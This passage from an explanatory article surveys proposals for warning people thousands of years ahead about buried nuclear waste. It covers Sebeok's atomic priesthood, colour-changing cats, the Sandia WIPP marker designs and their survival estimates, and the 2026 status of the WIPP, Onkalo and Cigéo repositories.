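This gives about 70% after 40 renewals. The Hungarian folklorist Vilmos Voigt suggested a similar safeguard, in which people would add translated signs in widening circles around the site and never remove the old ones.

### The atomic priesthood

Sebeok knew that nobody could force later generations to renew the message. He therefore proposed an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, experts in radiation sickness, linguists, anthropologists and others, who would choose their own successors and stay independent of governments. Only they would know the truth about the site. Everyone else would hear a legend, retold at a yearly ritual, that made them afraid to go there. Sebeok called this a "false trail". He said "atomic priesthood" was just a colourful name for a committee, but suggested that the priesthood might hint at supernatural punishment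 for people who neglected the message.

Real traditions give the idea some support. Many Fijian women avoid toxic fish during pregnancy without knowing the reason. A yearly ritual would also recur often enough for people to notice mistakes. But as far as is known, nobody invented the Fijian taboos to deceive people. The folklore specialists Sebeok consulted knew of no precedent for deliberately starting such a tradition. The closest parallel was the curses on Egyptian royal tombs, which did not stop robbers.

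A false legend would also be easy to disprove. Because the waste is hundreds of metres underground, someone who defied the legend and walked across the site would come home healthy. People who heard about this might stop believing that the place was dangerous.

A priesthood that kept the truth secret could enlarge the forbidden area or threaten its opponents, and nobody outside would know enough to correct it. In the Aboriginal system of owners and managers, by contrast, relatives outside the group that owns a story check how its owners tell it.

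The priests might also corrupt the message. Sebeok cited "Aspic's Mystery", a science-fiction story by Arsen Darnay in which priests who guard nuclear waste come to worship it and see radiation sickness as a sign of its love. Vedic reciters are a real example of people who have kept a ritual going long after most of them stopped understanding its words. The task force left the priesthood out of its final report.

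### Cats that change colour

In 1984, the German journal *Zeitschrift für Semiotik* published several proposals for warning people 10,000 years ahead about nuclear waste. The semioticians Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri proposed breeding cats that would change colour near radiation. People have lived with cats for thousands of years and will probably go on doing so. Songs, stories and proverbs would teach people to leave if a cat changed colour.

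The cat would detect the danger, so the story would need to preserve only a short rule, much like the one in the smong verse on Simeulue. The story wouldn't have to include the waste's location.

But the cats couldn't prevent anyone from drilling, because rock would block the radiation until some of the waste reached the surface. Changing colour also wouldn't benefit the cats, so unless people kept selecting for the ability, mutations and breeding with ordinary cats would probably remove it over several thousand generations. And if no cat changed colour for centuries, people would have little reason to repeat the story, as with any other warning about a rare event.

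Nobody has bred such a cat, but people have begun to create the folklore. In 2014 the podcast *99% Invisible* commissioned a song called "Don't Change Color, Kitty" from the musician Emperor X.

### Two designs for the New Mexico desert

In 1991 Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed the safety of WIPP for the government, asked 13 experts in two teams to design markers for it. The experts included linguists, anthropologists, astronomers, materials scientists and an artist. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes the results.

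Both teams layered their messages, so that a visitor who understood only the simplest would still get some warning. Team A arranged them like this:

| What the visitor should learn | Where Team A put it |
|---|---|
| People made something here, and it is dangerous | The shape of the site |
| A short written warning | Walls inscribed in about seven languages |
| What is buried, when, why and by whom | The same walls, in several of those languages |
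| Detailed records, maps and diagrams | Stone slabs in buried rooms |
| The complete official record | Archives elsewhere |

Team A wanted the place itself to frighten people. Jagged banks of earth would point outwards from an empty square, to suggest that nothing valuable was there. One line of the message read "no highly esteemed deed is commemorated here". The writing on the walls would be in the six official languages of the United Nations and Navajo, with space to add another. Pictures of faces would show horror and sickness. The entrances to the buried rooms would be big enough for a person but too small to remove a whole slab through.

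Team B relied more on pictures and explanation than on fear. It proposed earth banks about nine metres high around a ring of granite monoliths, with the fullest information in a granite structure at the centre. Buried capsules might contain wood that later scientists could date. The banks would include materials visible on radar, in case people surveyed the area from the air.

Both teams chose cheap materials so that nobody would steal them, and both rejected Sebeok's false trail. Team B argued that people who found one lie might disbelieve everything else. For the same reason, it wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste, not the whole 16 square miles of protected land. Someone who drilled inside a larger marked area and found nothing might ignore the warning next time.

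### Would the markers work?

The experts estimated the chance that their markers would survive and the chance that people would understand the surviving messages. Multiplying Team B's two figures gives the chance that someone drilling for water would find a marker and understand it:

| Future technology compared with that of the early 1990s | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
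|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.85 × 0.90 = 77% | 0.85 × 0.99 = 84% |
| Similar | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% |
| Less advanced | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% |

The 12% is less alarming than it looks, because a society with simpler technology would also find it harder to drill 657 metres down. The markers would probably do the most good in the first few centuries. Two teams on an earlier Sandia panel that imagined future societies expected drilling for oil and other resources near WIPP to end within 300 to 500 years.

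These figures are experts' guesses about their own designs. The members of Team A gave separate estimates and disagreed widely. Their estimates of the chance that water drillers in a less advanced society would understand a surviving message after 10,000 years ranged from 1% to 50%.

The study also assumed that anyone who understood the danger would stay away, which seems too optimistic. The women in Bandundu who shortened the soaking of cassava knew the risk and took it for the money.

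### The case for leaving a site unmarked

Two of the four teams on the earlier panel advised against marking WIPP, because markers would attract curious visitors. American rules required markers, so Sandia told the later experts to design the best system they could even if they preferred no markers.

The objection was still being discussed in 2017, at a session recorded in the *WM2017 Conference Panel Report*. One speaker, Kathleen Economy, agreed that curiosity was one of the original arguments against markers, and gave the Sphinx and the pyramids as examples. Another, Christine Gelles, warned that predictions of how people will react to barriers could be completely wrong. Team A's jagged banks might frighten visitors, but they might equally look like the ruins of a fortress worth digging up.

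An unmarked site is reasonably safe if nobody has a reason to dig there, but people do have reasons to dig at WIPP. In its 1985 guidance, the Environmental Protection Agency told planners to assume up to 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years in rock of this type. The waste area covers about half a square kilometre, so up to about 15 boreholes would hit it. A warning that stopped even half of them would be worth having, unless it attracted as many people as it deterred.

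The case for leaving a repository unmarked is stronger at Onkalo, Finland's repository for used nuclear fuel, because it is in hard bedrock without known valuable ores. In the documentary *Into Eternity* (2010), people who worked on the problem disagree about whether to mark it or let everyone forget it. But even without markers, future prospectors might detect and want the copper in the canisters' thick shells, which will total more than 20,000 tonnes. Team B likewise expected later societies to be able to find WIPP's filled shafts, because the filling would differ from the surrounding rock. If so, the people best able to reach the waste would have no warning unless the site was marked.

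### Several methods instead of one monument

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency spent most of the 2010s studying how to preserve knowledge of nuclear waste repositories. Its final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), recommends combining many methods because nobody can know which will last. It lists 35 methods under nine headings, including archives, markers, time capsules, education and art, continued oversight, and international cooperation.

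Archives would hold two main sets of records. A short "key information file" would explain to the public what the repository is and why people should leave it alone. Countries would distribute many copies in a common format. A much larger "set of essential records" would let specialists understand the site and judge its safety.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's approach differs from the Sandia project mainly in the role it gives living people. Sandia asked for markers that would work without further human attention. The agency wants regulators, local councils, museums and residents to keep passing on the knowledge for as long as they can, with markers and buried records as a backup in case they stop. People can also check whether this kind of transmission is working. If a survey finds that local children have never heard of the repository, a school can start teaching them about it, whereas a monument's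 designers can't correct a misunderstanding 3,000 years later.

Using several warning methods, like having several cultural parents, helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose each of four methods has a 20% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If they are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.8⁴). If all four depend on the same government and end when it does, the chance is still 20%. This is a good reason to keep copies of the records in other countries.

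### Three repositories in 2026

WIPP received its first waste in 1999. The U.S. Department of Energy's conceptual design for the site's markers uses many of the experts' ideas, including earth banks, granite monuments and buried rooms. The department plans to build the permanent markers after the plant closes, so nobody has yet tested the full design on visitors.

On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government granted Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, the first operating licence in the world for a used fuel repository, as Posiva announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). The company may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It must first finish its tests and pass an inspection, and it has not set a starting date. It expects to continue burying fuel until the 2120s,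 then fill in the tunnels and hand responsibility to the state.

Posiva must also store the essential records so that the state can use them after closure. Onkalo will close about four generations after it was designed, so the knowledge has to outlast living memory before the site is full. Until then, staff can teach their successors on the job, as carpenters do at Ise.

France's planned repository, Cigéo, is at an earlier stage. Starting in 2050, it would store about 83,000 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste 500 metres underground near the village of Bure. In September 2026, a commission approved the project after a public inquiry. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) describes this step as essential before the government can authorise the project. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l'autorisation de création* (2026) reports that the government then still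 had several steps to complete, and that local and environmental groups opposed the plan.

The commission asked for stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and over the regular reviews of whether to change or reverse the project. Such reviews could partly serve the same purpose as Sebeok's relay, because they would require each generation of politicians to learn about the site again while it is open. The French waste agency, Andra, also works with groups of residents near its sites on ways to pass on the memory of them. But under French safety guidance, designers cannot count on a deep repository being remembered for more than 500 years after it closes, and from then on they must assume that someone may drill into it by accident.
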